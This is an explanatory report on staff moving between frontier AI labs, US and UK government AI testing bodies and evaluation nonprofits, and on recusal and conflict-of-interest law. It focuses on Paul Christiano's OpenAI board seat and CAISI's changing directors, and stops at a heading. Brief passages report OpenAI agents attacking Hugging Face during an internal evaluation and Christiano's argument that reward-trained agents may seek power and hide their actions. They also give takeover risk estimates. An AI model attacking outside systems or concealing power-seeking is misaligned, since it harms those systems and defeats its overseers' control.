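# Staff movement between frontier AI labs, government AI safety bodies and evaluation nonprofits, and what it does to independence

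## Who moves, in which direction, and why it could matter

The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. In artificial intelligence, it involves a small group of people who know how to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Many of them have worked both for the companies that train those models and for the government offices and nonprofits that check them. Critics see this as a threat to the independence of the checks, while defenders reply that hardly anyone else knows enough to carry them out.

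### The three kinds of institution

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sets the threshold at models that take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. The labs hold the models and the records of how they built them, and they employ many of the people who understand them. Credibility is harder for them to get, because few outsiders are persuaded when a company vouches for its own product. It is also commercially valuable, since a better reputation for safety probably helps a lab attract talent and customers, according to Delaney and colleagues.

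Government AI safety bodies test the labs' models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest of them, which Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024, as technical offices without regulatory powers. They mainly run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as cyber attack or biological misuse. The British body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and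 puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a lab to do much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. Both rely on labs for access to models before release, and must recruit people who know how to use it.

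Evaluation nonprofits, such as METR, test AI models or review labs' safety claims. They too depend on the labs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a lab opts in or pays for them, and that labs largely decide what is tested, who tests it and what the public learns of the results. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This would give evaluators much better access, but they would also work alongside the people whose work they are reviewing.

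The labs can offer access and expertise, while the government bodies and nonprofits that check their work can offer credibility. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI representatives have argued that the labs need independent auditors if the government will not regulate. Analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to be setting the terms of their own oversight. An auditor's approval is of little use to a lab once outsiders stop believing that the auditor is independent. Hiring from the labs gives a checker the expertise it needs but can weaken that belief.

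### The directions of movement

A crossover occurs when someone moves between a lab, a government safety body and an evaluation nonprofit, or holds posts in two of them at once. Moves between these three kinds of institution can go in six directions. Each direction has recent examples, though some are only approximate because the person came from a policy post or a think tank rather than a body that tests models.

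- **Lab to government.** Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later, as Transformer reported.
- **Government to lab.** Dean Ball, who spent much of 2025 advising the White House on emerging technologies, joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*.
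- **Government to nonprofit.** Between those two posts Ball worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.
- **Lab to nonprofit.** Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) noted.
- **Nonprofit to government.** Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024, a hire that FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* recorded.
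- **Nonprofit to lab.** Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July 2026 and sat on the independent trust that watches over Anthropic's public mission; in August he became an Anthropic executive, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.
- **Two posts at once.** The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano, then still at CAISI, would join its board.

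Two people account for five of these seven lines. People in this field often work at several institutions in turn, so someone may feel loyal to a former employer while also wanting to please a future one.

### What independence means

An evaluator is independent in fact when the party being judged does not influence its judgement. It is independent in appearance when it has no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt that judgement. An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the other. A tester who owns shares in a lab may still report every flaw in its model, and a tester with no ties at all may tone down a report to keep the lab's cooperation. Rules on conflicts of interest mostly govern ties because outsiders can check ties but cannot observe how a tester reached a judgement.

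An evaluator can hold values and views about AI and still be independent in fact, provided these do not determine the result in advance. Kalkar and colleagues ask for neutrality, meaning that an evaluator should have no preferred finding and no interest in a particular outcome.

An evaluator's ties can be financial, organisational or political. Financial independence means the evaluator's income and holdings do not depend on the party it judges, whether through fees, shares or an expected salary. Organisational independence means the party being judged does not choose the evaluators, set the scope or deadline of their work, or decide what they publish. Political independence means elected officials and their staff cannot alter or suppress a finding because it is inconvenient.

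A body can have one of these without the others. The state funds CAISI, so it doesn't depend on the labs for money, but the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. Its staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the findings might now be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, which would give the industry influence through politics without anyone changing jobs. Others expected the closer tie to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer listed such links among the reasons for the institute's greater influence.

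### How movement could weaken judgement

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. Staff movement is one suspected cause, but not the only one. A testing body that needs a lab's goodwill to keep getting access to its models has a reason to go easy on the lab, even if none of its staff has ever worked for a lab or wants to. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported this kind of concern about oversight that relies on companies' voluntary commitments.

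The best-known mechanism is the prospect of a future job in industry. In *The Revolving Door in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013) set out the hypothesis that the prospect of lucrative employment acts as an implicit bribe, leading regulators to regulate lightly or not at all, even if nobody has made them an offer. They cite a 1986 study by Cohen of the US Federal Communications Commission, which found that commissioners who later took jobs in the industry voted more in its favour during their final year. An AI tester casts no votes and issues no fines, so leniency would be harder to see. The tester might set an easier test or describe a serious flaw as minor.

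Ties to a former employer bias judgement in a different way. A tester who left a lab with shares gains when the company's value rises and could lose money from a damaging finding about it. The tester may also gain from a damaging finding about a competitor. Selling the shares ends the financial interest, but the tester still has friends at the lab and perhaps takes pride in safeguards they helped design. The tester could also hold a grudge, which would bias them against the lab.

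Staff who move can also take confidential information to their new employer. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* lists this among the critics' charges, alongside leniency. A government tester may have seen several labs' unreleased models and their weaknesses, as well as the questions in unpublished tests. A lab that hired the tester could prepare for those tests and learn about its rivals. This could make later tests less reliable and put the other companies at a disadvantage, even if every judgement the tester made before leaving was sound.

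The last mechanism is shared assumptions, which can weaken oversight without any self-interest. People who learned the same trade in the same places tend to agree about which dangers matter, and an overseer who shares the industry's assumptions will not think to question them. Critics of the revolving door call this cultural capture, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning about a "monoculture" among AI evaluators and lab staff who share social networks, and add that bias can unconsciously affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue.

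### How movement could strengthen it

The case for movement starts with technical knowledge, because people learn how frontier models fail largely by working on them, and most of that work happens inside the labs. A former lab researcher is more likely to know which records to ask for and which reassuring results rest on weak tests. Transformer described CAISI as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and named Christiano as part of that talent.

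Expertise does not guarantee results. The same article found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. But UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so the comparison does not show how much it mattered who the staff were.

The prospect of a job in industry could also make overseers stricter, the opposite of the implicit bribe's effect. If companies hire former overseers for their skill, an ambitious overseer can show that skill by being strict. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, calls this the human-capital theory and says that scholars devised it because a growing number of studies found either no conclusive sign of capture or more aggressive regulation. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang use the term "bureaucratic capital" for a similar idea.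 If the theory applies to AI, a government tester who wants a job at a lab might do best by finding ways to make that lab's model fail.

The argument works only if employers value competence more than friendliness. PBS, in an account of the banking version, also warned that regulators may make rules needlessly complex because complexity raises the market value of their knowledge. An AI evaluator with the same incentive might build elaborate tests that reveal little about risk.

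Movement from overseer to company also has defenders, who claim that former regulators help firms comply, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The prospect of a later industry job may also help a poorly paid public body recruit people, though not necessarily keep them. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated banking regulators tended to leave sooner.

### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
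|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards a hoped-for employer | Testers who later join a lab treat it more mildly than colleagues do, most of all shortly before they leave | Leavers are as strict as those who stay, up to their last assignment |
| Shares in, or loyalty to, a former employer | Findings about the old company are milder than findings about its rivals; for shares, the gap narrows after a sale | Colleagues without the tie reach the same findings |
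| Confidential information carried across | After the hire, the lab improves on tests the newcomer knew and much less on new ones | The lab improves equally on both |
| Shared outlook | Evaluators from the same circles overlook the same risks, whether or not they ever worked for a lab | Outsiders with equal access choose similar tests and reach similar findings |
| Technical knowledge | Teams with former lab staff find flaws that other teams miss, given equal access and time | Such teams find no more than others |
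| Strictness as a display of skill | Testers who later join labs write harder tests and more critical reports; labs hire more of them when scrutiny is intense | Future leavers are the milder ones |

The predictions about leniency and strictness contradict each other, so evidence on the people who leave can in principle show which is right. A company's eagerness to hire them can't show this. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that financial firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% when the firms announced that they had hired a former regulator, but it notes that investors might have expected either favours or expertise.

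In AI, even the evidence on leavers is hard to gather. The comparison requires published findings and enough people to compare, but CAISI stopped publishing findings in June 2026, and the US institute had only around a dozen staff in 2024. Averages from other industries can't replace this evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the careers of 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies, of whom 495 had worked in government, but only 128 of those had stayed in the same sector. People who move between AI labs, government AI safety bodies and evaluation nonprofits stay in one narrow field by definition, where their knowledge is most useful and the possible conflict of interest is greatest.

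### Four remedies

Recusal means standing aside from a matter in which one has a conflict of interest. Divestiture means selling or giving up a financial interest to remove a conflict. A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving a post during which a rule bars certain jobs, contacts or assignments. Disclosure means making a tie known so that others can consider it when weighing that person's judgement.

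Each remedy suits some of the mechanisms better than others. Divestiture deals with shares but not loyalty. Recusal deals with both, but in a small institute it may take the only person who knows the lab's systems well off a test. A cooling-off period delays a hoped-for job and gives confidential information time to go out of date, but it may deter recruits who expect to return to industry. Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and prevents the least. According to Chicago Booth, former staff of the US securities regulator filed 789 notices over five years that they intended to represent companies before it, sometimes within days of leaving. None of the four remedies addresses a shared outlook, because it does not depend on any particular tie. To counter it, Kalkar and colleagues want technical specialists to work alongside evaluators from other disciplines and people with experience of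 the places where AI is used.

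## Paul Christiano: a government adviser on OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He was also advising CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models, at the time. A cooling-off period starts only when someone leaves a post, so it could not address the conflict between two roles he held at once. As a safeguard, Christiano promised to recuse himself from part of his government work.

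### From OpenAI to government

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR began as an evaluation project. He advised METR and sat on its board, but METR's page *Paul Christiano* now describes him as no longer affiliated.

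Christiano also had ties to Anthropic. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and that he left Anthropic's oversight body when he entered government in 2024.

The US AI Safety Institute made him its head of AI safety that April. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. He would also contribute guidance on conducting such tests and reducing the models' risks.

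In March 2024, before the appointment was official, VentureBeat reported, citing two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is an offshoot that gives great weight to the distant future. The sources also complained that officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

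These objections mostly concerned his outlook rather than his former employer, and resemble the worry about shared assumptions in section 1. No conflict-of-interest rule could have addressed the concern about his outlook, because believing that AI may be catastrophic is not a financial interest. In his favour, Christiano had already started one of the leading programmes for outside testing of the labs' models, which few other candidates could have claimed.

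### His government post after the appointment

Accounts conflict on what government post he held in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment described him, in the present tense, as a Senior Tech Advisor at CAISI. Axios wrote that he had "served" in that role. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a government safety office under the Commerce Department.

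Christiano was most likely still an adviser at CAISI when he joined the board. The notice is the better evidence, because its footnote about what he will do "as a Senior Technical Advisor" would have no purpose if he had already left. The office that Financial News describes sounds like CAISI itself, so the paper may have mistaken his giving up an earlier, more senior role for leaving altogether. Two days after the appointment, Raj still described him as a technology adviser to the US government in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

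He had a third post, as executive director of ARC. The profile *Paul Christiano*, on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him in that role and as a CAISI adviser at the same time.

It is less clear whether he was still advising the government two months later. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from 16 November, Patel (2026) introduced him as head of ARC and former head of AI safety at the US institute. He held the institute title in 2024 and had already given it up, so the introduction does not show that he had stopped advising.

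### What the Safety and Security Committee can decide

Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, shortly after two of the company's leading safety figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, and Fortune (2024) predicted that his role would attract scrutiny because Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety. At first the committee only made recommendations, as OpenAI explained when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who now chairs the committee, joined.

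The committee gained firmer powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the Foundation's control. Two state attorneys general reviewed the plan and attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's main powers:

- It oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models.
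- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area.
- It can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Members must consider only OpenAI's mission when they use these powers, not shareholders' financial interests. The company's board must do the same in safety and security matters.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony as encouraging but points to weaknesses. The members are all part-time, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.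 OpenAI hasn't explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval. The committee's most explicit power is over releases, but a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and it is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

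Christiano's seat also helps OpenAI meet a condition of the restructuring. Apart from Kolter, every Foundation director also sat on the board of the company that the Foundation oversees, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a commitment that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano appears to be the second, about seven weeks before the deadline. Axios reported that he would join both boards, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

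### The recusal and the law behind it

The footnote in OpenAI's notice promises that Christiano "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The main federal law behind such promises is 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful. The prohibition applies when four conditions hold:

1. The person works for the executive branch, whether full-time or as a temporary adviser.
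2. The person takes part in a matter personally and substantially. Making a recommendation or giving advice is enough.
3. The matter is a "particular matter".
4. The person knows that the matter would have a direct and predictable effect on a financial interest, either their own or one that the statute attributes to them.

**Attributed interests.** The statute treats the financial interests of an official's spouse and minor children as the official's own. It does the same for any organisation that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, or is negotiating with for future employment. Christiano has said that he owns no OpenAI equity, but he is a director of the Foundation, which does. KPBS (2025) put the Foundation's stake at about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. By September 2026, according to Not For Private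 Gain, the stake was worth close to $200 billion. A government decision that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would therefore cost the Foundation about $2 billion, and the law would treat that loss as Christiano's own. This applies even though the Foundation is a charity and its directors have promised to put safety before money.

The attribution also begins before the appointment. Federal ethics rules treat talks about a directorship as talks about employment, so Christiano would have had to recuse himself from matters affecting OpenAI once serious discussions about the seat began. The footnote does not give a start date.

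A **particular matter** is one in which the government's deliberation, decision or action focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of a discrete and identifiable class of them. A test of one company's model would almost certainly qualify. Rules for an industry can also qualify, and federal ethics regulations list safety standards for trucks on interstate highways as an example. A change in how taxpayers calculate depreciation does not qualify, because it affects a large and diverse group. Advice on how the country should prepare for AI in general would probably fall outside the statute for the same reason, but the statute might well cover advice on a security standard that only a handful of frontier labs would have to meet.

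A **special government employee** is someone whom an agency appoints to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Congress created the category so that the government could draw on outside experts without making them give up their careers. Christiano's other positions suggest that he may be one, but OpenAI's notice does not specify his type of appointment.

The category makes little difference because section 208 also covers special government employees. Special government employees who sit on federal advisory committees can get a waiver if the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict, but CAISI is a government office, not an advisory committee. An agency can grant any official an ordinary waiver if it finds that the interest is not substantial enough to affect the official's work, but it would struggle to find this about a stake of almost $200 billion.

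The category matters more under the laws on representing outsiders before the government. A regular federal employee generally may not act for a company before any federal agency. For a special government employee, the ban applies only to matters involving specific parties. It covers matters the person has worked on and, if they have served more than 60 days in the past year, matters pending in their own department.

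### Why recusal from OpenAI alone might not be enough

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased Anthropic model and finds that it can carry out serious cyber attacks. Anthropic delays the model, some of its customers go to OpenAI, and the Foundation's stake rises in value. A CAISI adviser on the Foundation's board would have helped produce a finding that benefited the Foundation, even though the test had nothing to do with OpenAI.

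The statute might not forbid this. An effect is direct only if a close causal link connects the government's action to the gain or loss, and predictable only if the possibility of the gain or loss is real rather than speculative. The size of the gain doesn't matter. In this example, the link depends on Anthropic's decision to delay, which CAISI cannot compel, and then on customers' choices. A lawyer could argue that this chain is too long. Another could reply that very few companies compete at the frontier, so a setback for one predictably helps the others.

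The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. An adviser with an interest in OpenAI might judge a rival's model harshly. But rival models often share weaknesses. A damaging finding about Anthropic's model could prompt colleagues to look for the same flaw in OpenAI's, so the adviser might prefer that nobody looked too closely at either.

Christiano's promise to recuse himself from all model evaluations avoided these arguments and probably went further than the law required. But it also meant that CAISI could no longer use him to design and run tests, the main work NIST had hired him to do.

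### What recusal leaves untouched

The footnote does not clearly rule out general advice on standards. The duties that NIST listed in 2024 included guidance on how to conduct evaluations and reduce risks, and it is unclear whether such guidance counts as an "OpenAI-related" matter or a "model evaluation". The guidance could still affect OpenAI, because a standard that required developers to test models before using them internally, rather than only before releasing them, could delay a lab by months. If the standard applied only to the few frontier labs, section 208 might bar Christiano from advising on it even if the footnote allows it. CAISI could settle the question by publishing a list of the subjects on which he may advise.

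Recusal also cannot remove whatever he learned in government about rival labs' unreleased models and the government's own tests. Federal law forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets or use non-public information for private gain. But knowing about a rival's progress could still influence him when he considers whether OpenAI should delay a model, and he may not notice. As a director, he also learns about OpenAI's plans and problems. Some of these would interest his government colleagues, but he owes duties of loyalty and care to the Foundation.

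Informal influence is the hardest to control. Christiano's colleagues may ask his opinion over lunch, or may soften a criticism of OpenAI because they respect him. They may also be harder on OpenAI to show they are not favouring him. A formal recusal covers what he does, and section 208 would make it a crime for him to advise on a test even in casual conversation. Neither affects what colleagues do out of respect for him or in the hope of a similar appointment.

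The recusal applies to his government role, not his role at OpenAI. If the committee considers a CAISI report on an OpenAI model, the footnote does not require him to stand aside, even if he designed the test behind the report. His participation might be useful, since he could explain what the result means, but he might also have to judge criticism of his own work.

Outsiders have few ways to check this. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments three months before he joined the board, so there are no new reports to compare with the earlier ones. There is no public evidence that his ties have altered a government finding, but the material needed to tell has not been released.

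### The arguments over the appointment

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he joined because he thought the danger from AI had become acute. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could lead to superintelligent systems within months. He also argued that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these estimates were subjective. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded as the situation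 required.

He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his presence on the board should not reassure anyone.

Financial News placed Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board among a series of hires that had fuelled suspicions that AI companies were recruiting officials to influence regulation. Another was Anthropic's appointment of Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, as a director in February. Even if Christiano never thought about a future job while he was in government, the prospect of a similar seat could act as the implicit bribe described in section 1 for testers who stay there.

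Some people in the AI safety field had a different objection. They argued that working with OpenAI makes researchers less willing to criticise it openly, and that the field would lose one of its most respected independent voices. Some also pointed to the agreement OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign, which included a promise not to disparage the company. Christiano has acknowledged signing the standard agreement and had not discussed it publicly before these critics raised it. Others replied that it is useful for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and argue from inside, even if they can then speak less freely in public, as long as others remain outside.

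The case for appointing Christiano is that the committee lacked his expertise. Part-time directors without their own staff depend on the company to tell them what went wrong and whether the remedy is adequate. Someone who has tested several labs' models for the government is better able to notice when a test was too easy or a safeguard was never put into practice. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that Christiano's government experience and technical judgement would strengthen their oversight. Taylor would be expected to praise his own appointee, but Not For Private Gain had independently asked for a second nonprofit-only director with expertise in safety and security. The campaign had also objected that two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

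Christiano's public statements since September are some evidence against the fear that he would fall silent. In the interview with Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also argued that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not giving the board's views.

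Few directors say such things about their own company, and these remarks could embarrass OpenAI. They show that Christiano is willing to criticise it in public, but not whether the committee follows his advice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed models. It wants this included in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which is due around the end of October 2026.

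## The directors of the US institute: Kelly, Burns and Fall

The directors of the US institute moved from one post to the next, unlike Paul Christiano, who worked there and held his government and OpenAI posts at the same time. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, later joined Anthropic. Collin Burns came from Anthropic and lost the post within days. Chris Fall came from government science and resigned after three months. Conflict-of-interest rules limit what officials may bring with them into government and what they may do afterwards, so they covered the moves to and from Anthropic, but no rule protected a director from dismissal.

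### Who led the institute, and when

Kelly became director in February 2024. She had been an economic policy adviser to President Biden, and an official told TIME that she had worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning. During her year in charge, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* linked her exit to the change of administration.

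Kelly later joined Anthropic, where she is Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's profile *Elizabeth Kelly*. It describes her work as ensuring that AI benefits all humanity, which doesn't suggest that she deals with government testers.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, which had by then become CAISI, but replaced him with Fall within days. Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk. He had also run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office.

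Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, but the department's statement in April had presented him simply as the next director. Quartz (2026) reported that officials gave no reason for his departure. The same Commerce official said that NIST director Arvind Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, which fits both a planned handover and a search that began when Fall decided to leave.

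Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, had led NIST only since 30 June. He became acting director of CAISI, and the department said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that Raman was still filling in. He therefore runs the government's main office for testing frontier models as well as the rest of NIST.

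### Two accounts of Burns's removal

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, in which the department had picked Burns but chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

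Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell's article originally said that he would leave CAISI, but a correction removed that claim. The Associated Press reported in November that the government had hired him and then fired him within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also said that the administration pushed him out as director after four days.

The Commerce Department's account is compatible with the Post's explanation, because the department said when it changed its mind but not why. The timing makes the Post's explanation plausible. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, and it was fighting the administration in court. Mitchell noted that this dispute would have made Burns's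 appointment significant.

The Commerce Department chose Burns and may not have consulted the White House properly, which could explain why the White House had to "realise" where he had worked even though his LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic. In October, a White House official complained of coordination problems with the department over CAISI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Most likely, Commerce picked Burns for his expertise and the White House objected to his former employer. The public evidence does not show who made the final decision.

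The ethics rules already had ways to deal with a conflict like Burns's, and they did not require the government to dismiss him. The argument for removing him was still respectable. The government was in litigation with Anthropic, and Burns would have led an office that tested the company's models, so any favourable finding could have looked like loyalty to his former colleagues.

### What a lab researcher gives up to enter government

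Burns gave up a job he had held since December 2024. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk reports whether he owned Anthropic shares, whether he sold them or what he lost by leaving. Labs commonly pay researchers partly in shares, so he probably had some to lose. Under a typical technology-company contract, employees earn their shares over four years, so someone who left after 16 months would forfeit about two-thirds of the original grant.

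A recruit who keeps shares has a conflict under section 208, the criminal statute described in section 2. The statute requires recusal rather than a sale, but the director of CAISI can hardly do the job without taking part in tests of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Federal ethics rules let an agency order an official to sell when recusal would seriously impair the official's ability to do the job. The official normally has up to 90 days to sell, but the agency can allow longer for unusual hardship.

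**Certificates of divestiture.** Selling can produce a large tax bill, and Congress created certificates of divestiture so that this would not deter people from public service. The tax code allows an official who sells property to comply with ethics rules to postpone the tax on the gain. It works as follows:

1. The official asks the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate, through their agency, and must receive it before selling.
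2. The official sells the shares.
3. Within 60 days, the official puts the proceeds into US government securities or a permitted diversified fund.
4. The official pays tax on the original gain only when they sell the new investment.

Suppose a researcher owns lab shares worth $5 million that cost her $200,000. If she sold them, she would owe about $1.14 million on the $4.8 million gain at the top federal long-term rate of 23.8%, which includes the tax on investment income. With a certificate, she can put the whole $5 million into a diversified fund and owe nothing for now. If she reinvests only $4 million, she owes tax immediately on the remaining $1 million. Her investment in the fund takes on the old shares' low cost for tax purposes, so the government eventually collects the tax unless the law provides some other relief.

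The certificate covers capital gains but not income taxed as wages, and many employee share awards are taxed as wages when the employee receives them. Special government employees, the temporary experts described in section 2, can't get one. The certificate also doesn't compensate for future growth, so if the lab doubles in value after the researcher sells, she misses out on another $5 million, less whatever her new fund earns.

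A certificate also does not help a recruit find a buyer for shares in a private company. These shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and the company's contracts often require its consent to a sale or give it the right to buy the shares first. Many employees can sell only when the company organises a sale to selected investors, which may happen once a year or less and may limit how much each person can sell. A recruit might have to accept a steep discount or give the shares away to meet the government's deadline.

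The recruit also needs the former employer's approval to sell their equity. The lab could approve the sale quickly to stay on good terms with CAISI, or delay it out of resentment at losing a researcher. The recruit would be asking a favour of a company that CAISI tests.

Keeping the shares isn't a practical alternative for a director. Federal regulations exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares from section 208, but the exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies. An agency would also struggle to justify a waiver for the head of a testing institute who owned millions of dollars in shares of a lab.

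### One year away from a former employer

Selling shares doesn't remove loyalty to former colleagues, so a separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers impartiality. An official has a "covered relationship" with anyone they worked for in the past year. If that former employer is a party to a matter, the official must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. If so, the official should stay out of the matter unless the agency authorises them to take part.

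Burns probably could not have worked on tests of Anthropic's models until about April 2027. The rule would not automatically have barred him from testing OpenAI's models, because he had joined Anthropic more than a year before entering government. He could have judged them immediately if he no longer owned OpenAI shares, even though he might still have had friends at the company.

The rule also applies only to matters that involve specific parties. A test of a named Anthropic model would almost certainly count, but a testing standard for all frontier labs would not. Burns could have helped write such a standard on his first day, even if it matched Anthropic's existing practices and forced its rivals to change theirs. If he still held Anthropic shares, section 208 might have barred him from doing so.

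The agency can also waive the recusal if the government's interest in the official's participation outweighs the concern about impartiality. It considers how important the official's role is, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to reassign the work. CAISI could often make a strong case for a waiver, because few people could replace a former lab researcher on a difficult test. But the researcher's knowledge may be most useful in testing their former employer's models, where a waiver would also most damage the appearance of independence.

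Under a related regulation, if a company makes an unusual payment of more than $10,000 to an employee after learning that they may enter government, the employee must generally stay out of matters involving that company for two years after receiving it. This could apply if a lab let a departing researcher keep shares that its ordinary rules would have cancelled. Letting researchers keep such shares might make it easier for experts to enter government, but it would also give them a reason to be grateful to the lab.

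If Burns had stayed, a deputy could have handled matters involving Anthropic for his first year while he led the rest of CAISI's work. The rules expressly provide for this arrangement. It would have been awkward, since Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models CAISI most needs to test, but CAISI could still have used his expertise in its work on the other labs.

### What a director may do after leaving

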